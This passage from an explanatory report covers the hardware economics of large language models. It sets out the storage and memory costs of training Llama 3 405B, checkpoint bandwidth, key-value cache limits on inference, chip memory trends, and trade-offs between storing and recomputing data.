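All of this has to be in fast memory. Persistent storage holds the training text and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model that let training resume after a failure. A checkpoint can leave out the gradients, which the computer recalculates at every step, so it takes about 14 bytes per parameter.

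### A documented case: Llama 3 405B

Meta released this model in July 2024. It is no longer near the frontier, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the hardware behind it in unusual detail. The model is dense, with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives

$$6 \times 4.05 \times 10^{11} \times 1.56 \times 10^{13} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

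which matches the figure in the paper.

Meta used up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips and measured about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, 41% of the maximum, in the main configuration. At that speed, training would take 26 million chip-hours. The actual total was 30.84 million, according to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which reproduces Meta's description of the models. With all 16,384 chips running throughout, that would take 78 days. The extra time included interruptions and training with long contexts, when the chips ran slightly slower.

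The text was small by comparison. Meta reports 3.94 characters per token for English, so at one byte per character, 15.6 trillion tokens take up about 61 TB. Storing the tokens as four-byte numbers takes nearly the same space. Lockwood's *storage for LLM training* likewise estimates a few terabytes per trillion tokens.

The training state comes to 6.5 TB by the standard count, or 7.3 TB if the gradients are 32-bit, as they were when Meta summed them. The chips had 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory each, or 1,311 TB in all. That is far more than one copy of the training state needs, but Meta divided the chips into 128 groups that worked on different text, and each group needed its own working copy of the parameters. The activations took up additional memory, and according to the paper, Meta fit them in without recomputation at the 8,192-token context.

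Leaving aside the activations, 81 H100s could hold the 6.5 TB, but they would have taken 43 years to complete the 30.84 million chip-hours of training. Meta bought thousands of chips for their processing power and got most of the memory as a result.

The persistent storage system had 7,500 servers with flash drives and a total capacity of 240,000 TB. It could transfer data at a sustained 2 TB/s and reach 7 TB/s for short periods. The training text would have filled fewer than two of these servers.

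### What each part costs

The table below uses August 2026 storage prices of $40 per terabyte for disk and $490 to $750 per terabyte for flash. It uses an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, which is a round figure rather than a price Meta disclosed. It excludes the cost of servers, buildings, networks and power.

| Item | Quantity | Purchase price | Relative to the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text on hard disk | 61 TB | about $2,500 | 0.0005% |
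| Training text on flash | 61 TB | $30,000–46,000 | under 0.01% |
| Drives for the whole storage system | 240,000 TB | $118–180 million | 24–37% |
| H100 chips | 16,384 | about $490 million | 100% |

Storing the text costs almost nothing, but a fast storage system big enough for the whole cluster is expensive. Much of that expense is due to the current shortage. The Russian site iXBT reported that the price of a small flash drive had quadrupled in a year. At a quarter of the 2026 price, Meta's drives would have cost $30 million to $45 million, less than a tenth of the cost of the chips.

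The system also served other work, and both drives and chips last much longer than one run. If their cost is spread over five years, 78 days of use comes to about $21 million for the chips and $5 million to $8 million for the drives. Neither the text nor a single checkpoint is large enough to explain why Meta built such a large system. The paper does mention that thousands of chips write checkpoints to it in short bursts that use all the available bandwidth.

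### Models since Llama 3

No comparably complete account of a frontier training run from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. Developers of open models often publish the number of parameters and tokens, which is enough to work out the processing, but they seldom describe their storage.

The available figures show how much the balance between storage and processing can vary. *UberWeb* lists Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on 36 trillion tokens, at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At four bytes per token, its training text takes up 144 TB, which would fit on five disks. That is more than twice the storage Llama 3's text needs, but Qwen3-8B took only about a twentieth of Llama 3's processing.

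Mixture-of-experts models need more memory relative to their processing. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, and trains on 30 trillion tokens. It needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what Llama 3 took, but its training state is 16 TB, about two and a half times as large, so its ratio of memory to processing is about ten times as high. Even so, 200 chips with 80 GB each could hold the training state, but they would take about four years to train the model at the speed per chip that Meta achieved.

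### When chips wait for storage

Reading the text from storage is unlikely to slow training. Llama 3's training processed 15.6 trillion tokens at an average of 2.3 million per second, or about 9 megabytes per second for the whole cluster. A single hard disk can read 300 megabytes per second. In practice, each group of chips reads its own share of the text and may read it out of sequence, which is slower, but storage can still supply text much faster than training needs it.

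Checkpoints are more demanding. In a 54-day period, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Faulty high-bandwidth memory caused 72 of them, and flash drives caused three. Because all the chips work in step, one failure can stop the whole job and force it back to the last checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost but takes more time.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes hardware benchmarks, suggests saving a checkpoint about 20 times between expected failures, so that a failure loses no more than 5% of the progress made since the previous failure. For 16,000 chips, this means a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes. If training has to pause during each save, the save must finish within 28 seconds to keep pauses to 5% of the time. MLCommons puts a checkpoint for a 405-billion-parameter model at 5.29 TB, which Meta's system could write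 in under three seconds. A system limited to 0.1 TB/s would take 53 seconds and leave the chips idle more than 9% of the time, equivalent to wasting about 1,500 chips worth about $46 million.

Larger clusters have more failures, so they need more frequent checkpoints and have less time to write each one. MLCommons calculates that a cluster of 100,000 chips needs to save a checkpoint every 1.5 minutes and write it in 4.4 seconds. For a trillion-parameter model, whose checkpoint is 15 TB, this requires a write bandwidth of about 3.4 TB/s.

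These figures assume that the chips wait until the checkpoint has reached shared storage. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) finds that many training programs do make them wait. The alternative is to save quickly to memory or flash drives inside each server, resume training, and copy the checkpoint to shared storage in the background. The chips then wait only for the first, local save. The shared system falls behind only if it hasn't finished copying one checkpoint when the next is due. The bandwidth it needs is

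$$\text{bandwidth} = \frac{\text{checkpoint size}}{\text{interval} \times \text{overlap}}$$

where the overlap is the fraction of the interval spent copying. With 5.67 TB (14 bytes per parameter), a 15-minute interval and an overlap of 10%, Llama 3 would have needed 0.063 TB/s, about a thirtieth of what Meta's system could sustain.

*Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) covers 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs, with models from 45 billion to over a trillion parameters. The runs copied checkpoints to shared storage at only 0.05 to 0.2 TB/s, and copying took less than 10% of the time in almost every run. One run of an 800-billion-parameter model produced a checkpoint every 40 minutes, and each took 3.6 minutes to copy.

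Lockwood's *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*, a larger analysis of 931 training jobs, found a typical interval of 10 minutes. Most reading happened in one burst at the start of a job, with hardly any afterwards. Lockwood works for VAST Data, which sells storage, and his data come from its customers, but a storage seller has little obvious reason to tell customers they need less speed. He couldn't see the drives inside the servers, so he may have missed some waiting there. He also notes that fast storage uses power that could run more processors. In his example, ten times the bandwidth for the same capacity takes an extra 191 kilowatts, enough for about 100 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

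A developer needs only the latest few checkpoints to recover from a failure, and keeping all of them is expensive. Keeping every Llama 3 checkpoint, at one every 9.3 minutes for 78 days, would have taken about 64,000 TB, a thousand times as much as its training text. The trillion-parameter model on 100,000 chips would write over 14,000 TB of checkpoints a day, enough to fill nearly $600,000 worth of hard disks.

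### Video and records of agents' work

Video needs far more storage than text for the same number of tokens. Epoch AI assumes that one second of video yields about 30 tokens. High-definition video at 5 megabits per second takes up 625,000 bytes per second, or about 21,000 bytes per token, compared with four bytes per token for text. Producing 15.6 trillion tokens from video would take 520 billion seconds of footage and about 325,000 TB of storage, more than Meta's whole system held. That much storage costs about $13 million on disk, or $160 million to $244 million on flash.

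Once a program has converted the video into tokens, they take up no more space than text. A developer could then delete the footage, but would have to collect it again to try a better conversion method. If a model instead uses 300 tokens per second of video, the footage needed for the same number of tokens falls to about 33,000 TB.

Disks would still be able to supply the data fast enough. Reading 325,000 TB over 78 days requires about 0.05 TB/s, and the almost 11,000 disks needed just to hold the footage can together read at more than 3 TB/s.

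Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts, creates another kind of data. Suppose an agent makes 100 million attempts, each 100,000 tokens long. The records contain 10 trillion tokens, or 40 TB of text. If each attempt also includes 100 screenshots of 200 kilobytes each, the total rises to about 2,000 TB. Saving one gigabyte of files from the agent's computer after every attempt adds another 100,000 TB, which would fill about $4 million worth of disks.

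Agent training takes a lot of processing even if the developer keeps only the text. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also counts as 2 FLOP per parameter. Training on that token takes another 6 FLOP per parameter. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, generating 10 trillion tokens and training on all of them takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost as much as Meta used to train the original. Some methods also run other models to judge the attempts, which takes more processing. Agent training can need a lot of storage when developers save whole computer environments, but the text alone takes little.

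### Could the training data run out?

The supply of useful text is a separate limit. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough for training and allows for using the same text several times. All of it would fit on 40 hard disks. Meta trained Llama 3 on about a twentieth of the 300 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about an eighth.

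Epoch gave an 80% chance that developers would be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how they divide processing between bigger models and more text. If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, a hundredfold increase in processing requires ten times as much text. At that rate, a run with 400 times Llama 3's processing would need about 310 trillion tokens, roughly the entire stock. Epoch assumed fewer tokens per parameter than Meta used, so it estimated that the stock could supply a run of up to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a scale it expected developers to reach in 2028.

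Developers often use more text than this because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Epoch calls this overtraining. With five times as many tokens per parameter as would be best for training alone, the stock of text would last until 2027. With a hundred times as many, it would have run out in 2025. Developers could also make models bigger without adding text. Epoch estimated that this could bring gains equivalent to another hundredfold increase in processing before progress levelled off.

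Epoch had already revised its forecast once. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) originally predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate of good text about fivefold. Other researchers found that models could learn from the same text several times with little loss, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The usable stock therefore depends on training methods as well as on how much people write.

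Growth in demand for training text has also been hard to predict. In 2024, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor (*Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*) that training data was growing 200% a year, while the internet grew about 7%. At that rate, training sets would grow from Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens to 140 trillion in 2026. Qwen3's 36 trillion is well below that, though the largest developers mostly keep their figures secret. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that growth in pretraining, the stage that uses most of the text, paused because companies ran short of chips and researchers found more efficient ways to turn processing into performance. When growth pauses, the supply of text lasts longer than a forecast of steady growth would predict.

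Reinforcement learning can use more processing without more human text, because the model generates its own attempts. So can synthetic data, which is text that models write for training. Meta used model-generated examples for most of the final stage of Llama 3's training, in which the model learned to follow instructions. In 2024, Epoch AI considered synthetic data reliable only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can often check the answers. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* said that finding enough data for the largest training runs of 2030 might be challenging, but that synthetic data, images, audio and video should make the problem surmountable. The limit is still very uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that text and these other media would supply between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, not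 counting synthetic data.

These methods ease the shortage of text but require more processing, human work and money. Generating 300 trillion tokens with a model the size of Llama 3 405B would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than six times the processing Meta used to train it, and the generated text might still add little to what the old model had already learned. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks with checkable results, and people have to write many of these tasks. The blogger willdepue argues in *A Stargate for Data* that AI companies are heading for more than $100 billion a year in spending on data by 2030. This is one person's extrapolation, but if it is roughly right, data will compete with chips for the same money. In 2024, by contrast, Epoch found that the leading companies spent far less on data than on processing.

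## Why does memory often limit a model once it is running?

A developer who buys thousands of chips to train a model gets plenty of memory as well as processing power. Running the trained model uses the same hardware very differently, because the model generates its answer one token at a time.

### How a language model answers

A model answers a prompt in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. The chip fetches the first layer's parameters from memory, applies them to every token, then does the same for each remaining layer. This single pass through the model also produces the first token of the answer.

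During decode, when the model writes its answer, each new token depends on the one before it, so every token needs its own pass through the model. The parameters take up far too much space to stay on the processor between passes, so the chip has to fetch them from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) each time. A mixture-of-experts model fetches only the parameters active for that token. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the chip fetches the parameters once to read the prompt and about 500 times to write the answer.

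### The roofline rule

A chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace:

$$\text{time} \geq \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak FLOP/s}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bandwidth}}\right)$$

Under what engineers call the roofline rule, after the shape of its graph, a chip's running time is set by the larger of two terms, the time it spends computing and the time it spends fetching data from memory. Which is larger depends on the work's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip does for each byte it fetches. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it needs 989 / 3.35 ≈ 295 operations per byte to stay busy.

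Llama 3 70B, a smaller relative of the 405B model, shows how far a single user falls short of that. Its parameters take up 140 GB as 16-bit numbers. Janapa Reddi (2026) points out in *MLSYS·IM* that this is too much for one 80 GB H100. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, a combined bandwidth of 26.8 TB/s and a peak of 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It still needs 295 operations per byte, because its peak arithmetic rate and bandwidth are both eight times those of one H100.

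To generate one token for one user, the server does 2 FLOP per parameter, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ in all, which takes 0.018 milliseconds. Reading the 140 GB of parameters from memory takes 5.2 milliseconds, so the server generates at most 191 tokens per second and its arithmetic units are busy 0.3% of the time. Each parameter takes up 2 bytes, so the arithmetic intensity is 1 FLOP per byte.

Operators raise the intensity by batching, which means fetching the parameters once and using them to generate a token for each of many users. The table below includes only the parameters.

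| Users in the batch | Time to fetch parameters | Time for arithmetic | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 ms | 0.018 ms | 191 | 191 |
| 100 | 5.2 ms | 1.8 ms | 191 | 19,100 |
| 295 | 5.2 ms | 5.2 ms | 191 | 56,500 |
| 600 | 5.2 ms | 10.6 ms | 94 | 56,500 |

Each additional user adds almost no time until the batch reaches 295 users. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and a bigger batch only slows everyone down. Switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't move the threshold on an H100, because it halves the bytes and also doubles the speed of the arithmetic.

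A mixture-of-experts model needs a much bigger batch before processing power replaces memory as the limit. Different users' tokens activate different parameters, so the chip must fetch nearly all of them for a large batch, even though each token uses only a few. If each token uses a twentieth of the parameters, the threshold rises from 295 users to about 5,900.

### Measurements on real chips

AIMultiple, an industry analyst, ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a single H100 and measured a total output of 237 tokens per second with one request at a time, 1,271 with eight and 2,121 with sixteen. Batching sixteen requests raised total output about ninefold, less than the simple rule predicts, because each user's speed fell from 237 to 133 tokens per second. The model is a mixture of experts, so some of the slowdown probably came from fetching more parameters as the batch grew.

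Comparing the H200 with the H100 better isolates the effect of memory, because both have the same processor. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, from SemiAnalysis, lists the H200 with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, against 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s for the H100. If arithmetic were the limit, the new memory would make no difference. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the investment firm Wing VC, the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much output as the H100 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, though that is the most favourable case.

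Bandwidth rose only 1.43-fold, so it can't account for the whole gain. The extra capacity probably explains the rest. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter leaves 10 GB free on an H100 and 71 GB on an H200. Each user in a batch needs some of that space for the key-value cache, so the H200 has room for a much bigger batch.

### The key-value cache

The attention step compares each new token with the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. These lists don't change once the model has calculated them, so the server keeps them in the key-value cache. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for each new token, which would take the eight-chip server more than two seconds at a length of 131,072 tokens.

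The size of the cache for one user is

$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times L \times h \times d \times n \times b$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, $L$ is the number of layers, $h$ the number of key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values in each layer), $d$ the length of each list, $n$ the number of tokens in the context, and $b$ the bytes per number. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads with lists of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes up

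$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

A token takes about four bytes on disk, but its cache entry is some 80,000 times larger. A full context of 131,072 tokens is about half a megabyte of text, but its cache takes up 42.9 GB. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the same figure. At the 2026 price of HBM, one user's full cache occupies about $700 worth of memory.

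Earlier models needed an even larger cache for the same context length. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 key-value heads in each layer, and Patel and Singh calculate that its cache would take up 618 GB for a context of this length, compared with 350 GB for its parameters. Llama 3 needs a smaller cache because eight attention heads share each set of keys and values. Some newer models compress the cache instead.

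### How the cache limits the number of users

With Llama 3 70B loaded, the eight-chip server has 500 GB left for caches. The table shows how many users fit and how long each decode step takes when the memory is full. The times are calculated from peak speeds and leave out communication between chips, so a real server would be slower in every row.

| Context per user | Cache per user | Users that fit | Time to read memory | Time for arithmetic | Tokens per second, total |
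|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 0.34 GB | 1,490 | 24 ms | 27 ms | 55,000 |
| 4,096 tokens | 1.3 GB | 372 | 24 ms | 7.1 ms | 15,600 |
| 32,768 tokens | 10.7 GB | 46 | 24 ms | 1.3 ms | 1,900 |
| 131,072 tokens | 42.9 GB | 11 | 23 ms | 0.7 ms | 480 |

From the second row to the last, contexts become 32 times longer and total output falls by about the same factor. The server costs the same to run, so each token costs over 30 times as much, and the arithmetic units are busy only 3% of the time.

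Besides storing each user's cache, the chip has to read it at every step. Batching doesn't reduce this reading per user, because users can't share a cache unless their texts begin identically. Llama 3 70B does about 8 operations for each byte of cache it reads, however many users there are. When each user's context exceeds about 1,500 tokens, reading the cache takes longer than all the arithmetic for that user's next token, so memory reads limit how fast the model writes, whatever the batch size.

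Limited bandwidth may even force an operator to leave some of a server's memory empty. A full server reads nearly all of its 640 GB at every step, which takes 24 milliseconds, so each user gets about 42 tokens per second. To offer each user 100 tokens per second, the server has to finish each step in 10 milliseconds, during which it can read 268 GB. The parameters take up 140 GB of that, leaving 128 GB for users' contexts. At 32,768 tokens per context, that is enough for 11 users, although the memory has room for 46.

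### Why agents make this worse

An agent works in many short turns. In each one, it writes a command and adds the result to its context. Artificial Analysis, which runs a benchmark of this kind of work, describes sessions that grow past 100,000 tokens even though many outputs are only a few hundred tokens long. Most of the context is unchanged from the previous turn, so the server takes that part from the cache and processes only the new text.

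Reusing the cache saves a great deal of arithmetic, but it requires storing the cache from one turn to the next. While an agent waits for a program to finish, the server can keep the agent's cache in HBM that another user could have had, move it to slower memory, or discard it and recalculate it later.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions have grown rapidly since November 2025 and now dominate AI providers' traffic. Its benchmark for such work has contexts of up to a million tokens, and the server can take more than 95% of the input from the cache. Llama 3 70B stores 327,680 bytes per token, so a million tokens would need 328 GB, and an eight-H100 server running the model would have room for just one session. Models built for contexts that long, unlike Llama 3, tend to store less per token. They still need a separate cache for each session, and an agent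 that delegates work to sub-agents may need several at once.

### How the hardware has changed

NVIDIA's published specifications show how the balance between arithmetic and memory has shifted. The last column gives the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit for a dense model, ignoring the cache.

| Chip, first shipped | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth | HBM | Threshold batch size |
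|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 2020 | 312 | 2.0 TB/s | 80 GB | 153 |
| H100, 2022 | 989 | 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB | 295 |
| H200, 2024 | 989 | 4.8 TB/s | 141 GB | 206 |
| B200, 2024 | 2,250 | 8 TB/s | 180 GB | 281 |
| Rubin, 2026 | 4,000 | 20–22 TB/s | 288 GB | 182–200 |

From the A100 to the B200, arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold, memory bandwidth fourfold and memory capacity a little more than twofold. But nearly all of the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth opened with the H100. The B200 has about the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic as the H100, and Rubin has more bandwidth relative to its 16-bit arithmetic than either.

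With 4-bit numbers, the gap between processing speed and memory bandwidth is still widening. From the B200 to the Rubin chip, processing speed in this format rose more than fivefold, from 9 × 10¹⁵ to 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, while bandwidth rose less than threefold. The threshold is 281 users for the B200 and about 570 to 625 for Rubin. Whether memory is falling behind therefore depends on how low a precision the model can tolerate.

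Chips now provide less memory for each operation than they used to, although models need more. *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research report (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025), finds that arithmetic per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold from the V100 to the GB200. Most of this must come from shorter number formats, because at a constant 16 bits the ratio has at most roughly tripled. The report's other comparison, which depends less on the format, is between models. From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, the number of operations per token relative to the model's size in memory fell about tenfold, largely because newer models activate only a small fraction of their parameters.

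Designers can't add bandwidth freely, partly because moving data takes a lot of energy. Patel and Singh cite estimates of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching eight bytes from DRAM outside the chip, compared with a few picojoules for one operation. Those estimates date from an older manufacturing process, and HBM uses less energy because it sits beside the processor. Even so, fetching a byte from memory still takes far more energy than an operation.

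### Growth in the world's total bandwidth

In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s (90% confidence interval 68 to 75 million), and that the total was growing 4.1-fold a year (4.0 to 4.5). Epoch multiplied each chip type's quarterly shipments by its bandwidth. NVIDIA reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch estimated the split from news reports and company statements. The estimate covers the five largest chip designers and includes chips not yet installed.

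Total computing capacity grew more slowly, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), according to Epoch AI's *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). This interval barely overlaps the one for bandwidth, so bandwidth has probably grown faster than arithmetic worldwide, even though comparing the A100 with the B200 suggests the opposite. One reason is the H200, which added 43% more bandwidth without any more arithmetic.

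Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's computing capacity at more than 15 million H100s at peak 8-bit speed, or about 3 × 10²² operations per second. Dividing this by the world's total memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s gives a rough average of 420 operations per byte, compared with 590 for an H100 at 8 bits. The compute total may be a few months older than the bandwidth total, and compute grows by about a third every three months, so the true average could be close to the H100's. Either way, the world's chips do not seem to have less bandwidth relative to their computing speed than the H100 did in 2022. Memory became a bigger problem mainly because contexts grew longer and models activated fewer of their parameters.

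Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the 4.6-fold growth in capacity by its inference index. The index, described in iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, NVIDIA's GB300 equals eight H200s although its memory is less than twice as fast, so bandwidth alone is a poor guide to how well a chip runs agents.

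The index measures what the hardware could do with ideal software. When Epoch checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. Epoch also expects growth to slow, since moving from the GB300 to the next system, the Vera Rubin VR200, raises the index only about 2.2-fold.

### When arithmetic is still the limit

Prefill is usually limited by arithmetic speed. With a 10,000-token prompt, the chip uses each parameter 10,000 times per fetch. For Llama 3 70B on eight H100s, the arithmetic takes about 0.18 seconds at peak speed, while fetching the parameters takes about 0.005 seconds. Li and colleagues calculate that decode in the Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

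They also find that prefill is moving towards the memory limit as models become sparser. If a twentieth of the parameters are active for each token, a 1,000-token prompt uses each parameter about 50 times on average, well below the 295 uses an H100 needs to avoid that limit.

On a busy server, reading prompts can take more time than writing answers. Suppose 372 users each send a 3,600-token prompt and receive a 500-token answer. At peak speed, reading all the prompts takes about 24 seconds, while writing all the answers takes no more than 12 because the server writes them as a single batch. In that case, faster arithmetic would help more than faster memory. If the server has 95% of each prompt in its cache, as it might with agents, reading takes little more than one second and memory is the limit again.

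Artificial Analysis notes that some providers run prefill and decode on separate machines because the two phases need such different hardware. They can then choose chips with more processing power for prefill and chips with more memory bandwidth for decode.

Most training is also limited by arithmetic, since the model processes whole texts in parallel. In the main part of Llama 3's training, each text was 8,192 tokens long, so processing even one uses each parameter far more than 295 times per fetch. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them, and this writing is ordinary decode, which depends on memory in the same way.

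### Trading capacity for bandwidth

Some designers avoid HBM by keeping the model in SRAM, a type of memory built into the processor. SRAM is extremely fast but takes up so much space that a chip can hold very little of it. Caballo Compute's *InferBench* estimates that a chip from the company Groq has about 230 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 TB/s. If those figures are right, the chip can read its entire memory in about 3 microseconds, whereas an H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its own.

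The drawback is that a 70-billion-parameter model, which would fit on a single H100 at one byte per parameter, needs about 300 of these chips just to hold its parameters. Long contexts add many more. The 42.9 GB cache for one full-length Llama 3 70B session would take another 187 chips, as would each additional session of that length. The design therefore suits services with short contexts and users who will pay for very fast answers.

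Li and colleagues propose adding capacity instead. In their design, several processors share a large pool of LPDDR6, a cheaper type of DRAM, through a fast connecting chip, and hardware moves data into each processor's own memory just before it is needed. They have tested the design only in simulation, where four processors arranged this way matched or outperformed a conventional server with eight H200s. If a physical version did as well, that would mean half the processors in the conventional server were there mainly for their memory and connections. The design's performance depends on connecting the shared pool at roughly the speed of HBM.

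## Can storage replace processing, or processing replace storage?

A program can store a result for reuse or recompute it each time it is needed. AI developers do both, so they can sometimes ease a shortage of memory with extra processing, or the reverse. How much this helps depends on how much of one resource they must use to save a given amount of the other.

### A machine that only looks up its replies

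In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that relies almost entirely on storage to hold a conversation. Programmers write down a sensible reply to everything a person might type, then a reply to everything the person might type after that, and so on for an hour's conversation. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the stored reply. Block argued that this machine would talk as well as a person but have "the intelligence of a toaster", so sensible behaviour does not prove intelligence.

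Block also considered the objection that the list would be impossibly long. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words (a figure he calls arbitrary) and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different conversations. A more economical version of the machine stores only one reply to each thing the person might say, so the number of possible conversations depends only on the person's 50 sentences. The table shows how many replies this version needs for its final turn, at about 100 bytes per reply.

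| Exchanges | Stored replies | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | 100,000 TB |
| 2 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁰ TB |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ | more replies than there are atoms in the Earth (about 10⁵⁰) |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | more than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰) |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ | an hour's conversation |

Storing a reply to every possible remark is feasible for a single exchange. The replies would fit on about 3,300 hard disks costing $4 million and take up less than half the capacity of the storage system Meta used for Llama 3. Adding a second exchange would raise the cost to $4 × 10²¹, more than 30 million times the world's annual economic output. Even if the person could choose from only 1,000 remarks per turn, the list would have more entries by the 27th exchange than there are atoms in the observable universe.

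The computer scientist Stuart Shieber concluded that a machine relying on memorised replies could pass a conversational test of no more than a few seconds. He based this on the physical limits on how much information space can hold and how fast information can travel, and summarises the argument in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

This does not refute Block's philosophical argument, which requires only that the machine be logically possible. He suggested that a smaller list combined with simple tricks might do as well as an ordinary, easily distracted person, but he accepted that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion. A practical system has to compute most of its replies. Llama 3 405B can reply at any point in any of these conversations with only 0.81 TB of parameters, because it uses the same stored numbers for all of them.

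### How little memory a computation could use

The opposite extreme is a computer that stores as little as possible and recomputes everything else. Ryan Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any computation of $t$ steps can be done with an amount of memory proportional to at most

$$\sqrt{t \log t}$$

The best previous result, from the 1970s, was $t / \log t$. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the new limit is about 6 million units of memory, down from about 25 billion. The theorem applies to multitape Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on several long tapes.

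The proof divides the computation into blocks of $b$ steps. Working out the result of one block requires the results of a few earlier blocks, which in turn depend on still earlier ones, back to the start. These dependencies form a tree up to about $t/b$ levels high. The obvious method keeps a result of size $b$ for each level, which takes about $t$ units of memory in all. Williams instead used an algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz that reuses the same space at every level and adds only about $\log b$ units per level. The total is then roughly

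$$b + \frac{t}{b} \log b$$

which is smallest when $b$ is close to $\sqrt{t \log t}$.

This saves memory but takes far more time. The method repeatedly recomputes the same blocks, and part of the work on each block takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with $b$. A computation of a million steps has blocks of about 4,500 steps, and 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ is more than 10¹³⁰⁰. Williams lists finding a faster version as an open problem. He was able to extend the theorem to random-access computers, which can jump to any memory location, only for programs whose pattern of reads and writes is predictable in advance.

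Even if the method were fast, it might not save much memory in AI training. Training Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each operation counts as one step and each unit of memory as one bit, the formula gives about 7 TB, nearly the same as the 6.5 TB that the training state needed. The comparison is crude because the theorem leaves out constant factors. The theorem also doesn't count the memory that holds the input, so the training text would need separate storage.

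### Recomputing during training

A much milder form of recomputation is common in training. Instead of storing every activation for the backward pass, a developer can save activations at only a few layers. When the backward pass reaches the layers between two saved ones, the computer recomputes their activations by running the forward pass again from the earlier saved layer.

Llama 3 405B has 126 layers. Saving only the input to every eleventh layer, and recomputing one group of eleven at a time, reduces the activations held in memory from 126 layers' worth to at most about 22. The recomputation amounts to one extra forward pass, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, so training takes a third more arithmetic. *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (Chen et al., 2016) reports that this method cut memory use from 48 GB to 7 GB on a 1,000-layer image-recognition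 network, while training took about 30% longer.

Recomputing activations instead of storing them slows training but does not change its results. For Llama 3 405B, a third more processing would have added about 10 million chip-hours. Meta avoided most of this because its thousands of chips already had enough memory for the activations. Recomputation also does not reduce the memory needed for parameters, gradients and optimiser records.

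### Rebuilding the key-value cache

A similar trade can shrink the key-value cache, which holds the keys and values for every token in the context. Each layer calculates its keys and values from the same input. *XQUANT* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) stores only that input and recalculates the keys and values whenever the model needs them. In older models, where the input is the same size as the keys alone, this halves the size of the cache. The rest of the savings come from storing the input in fewer bits.

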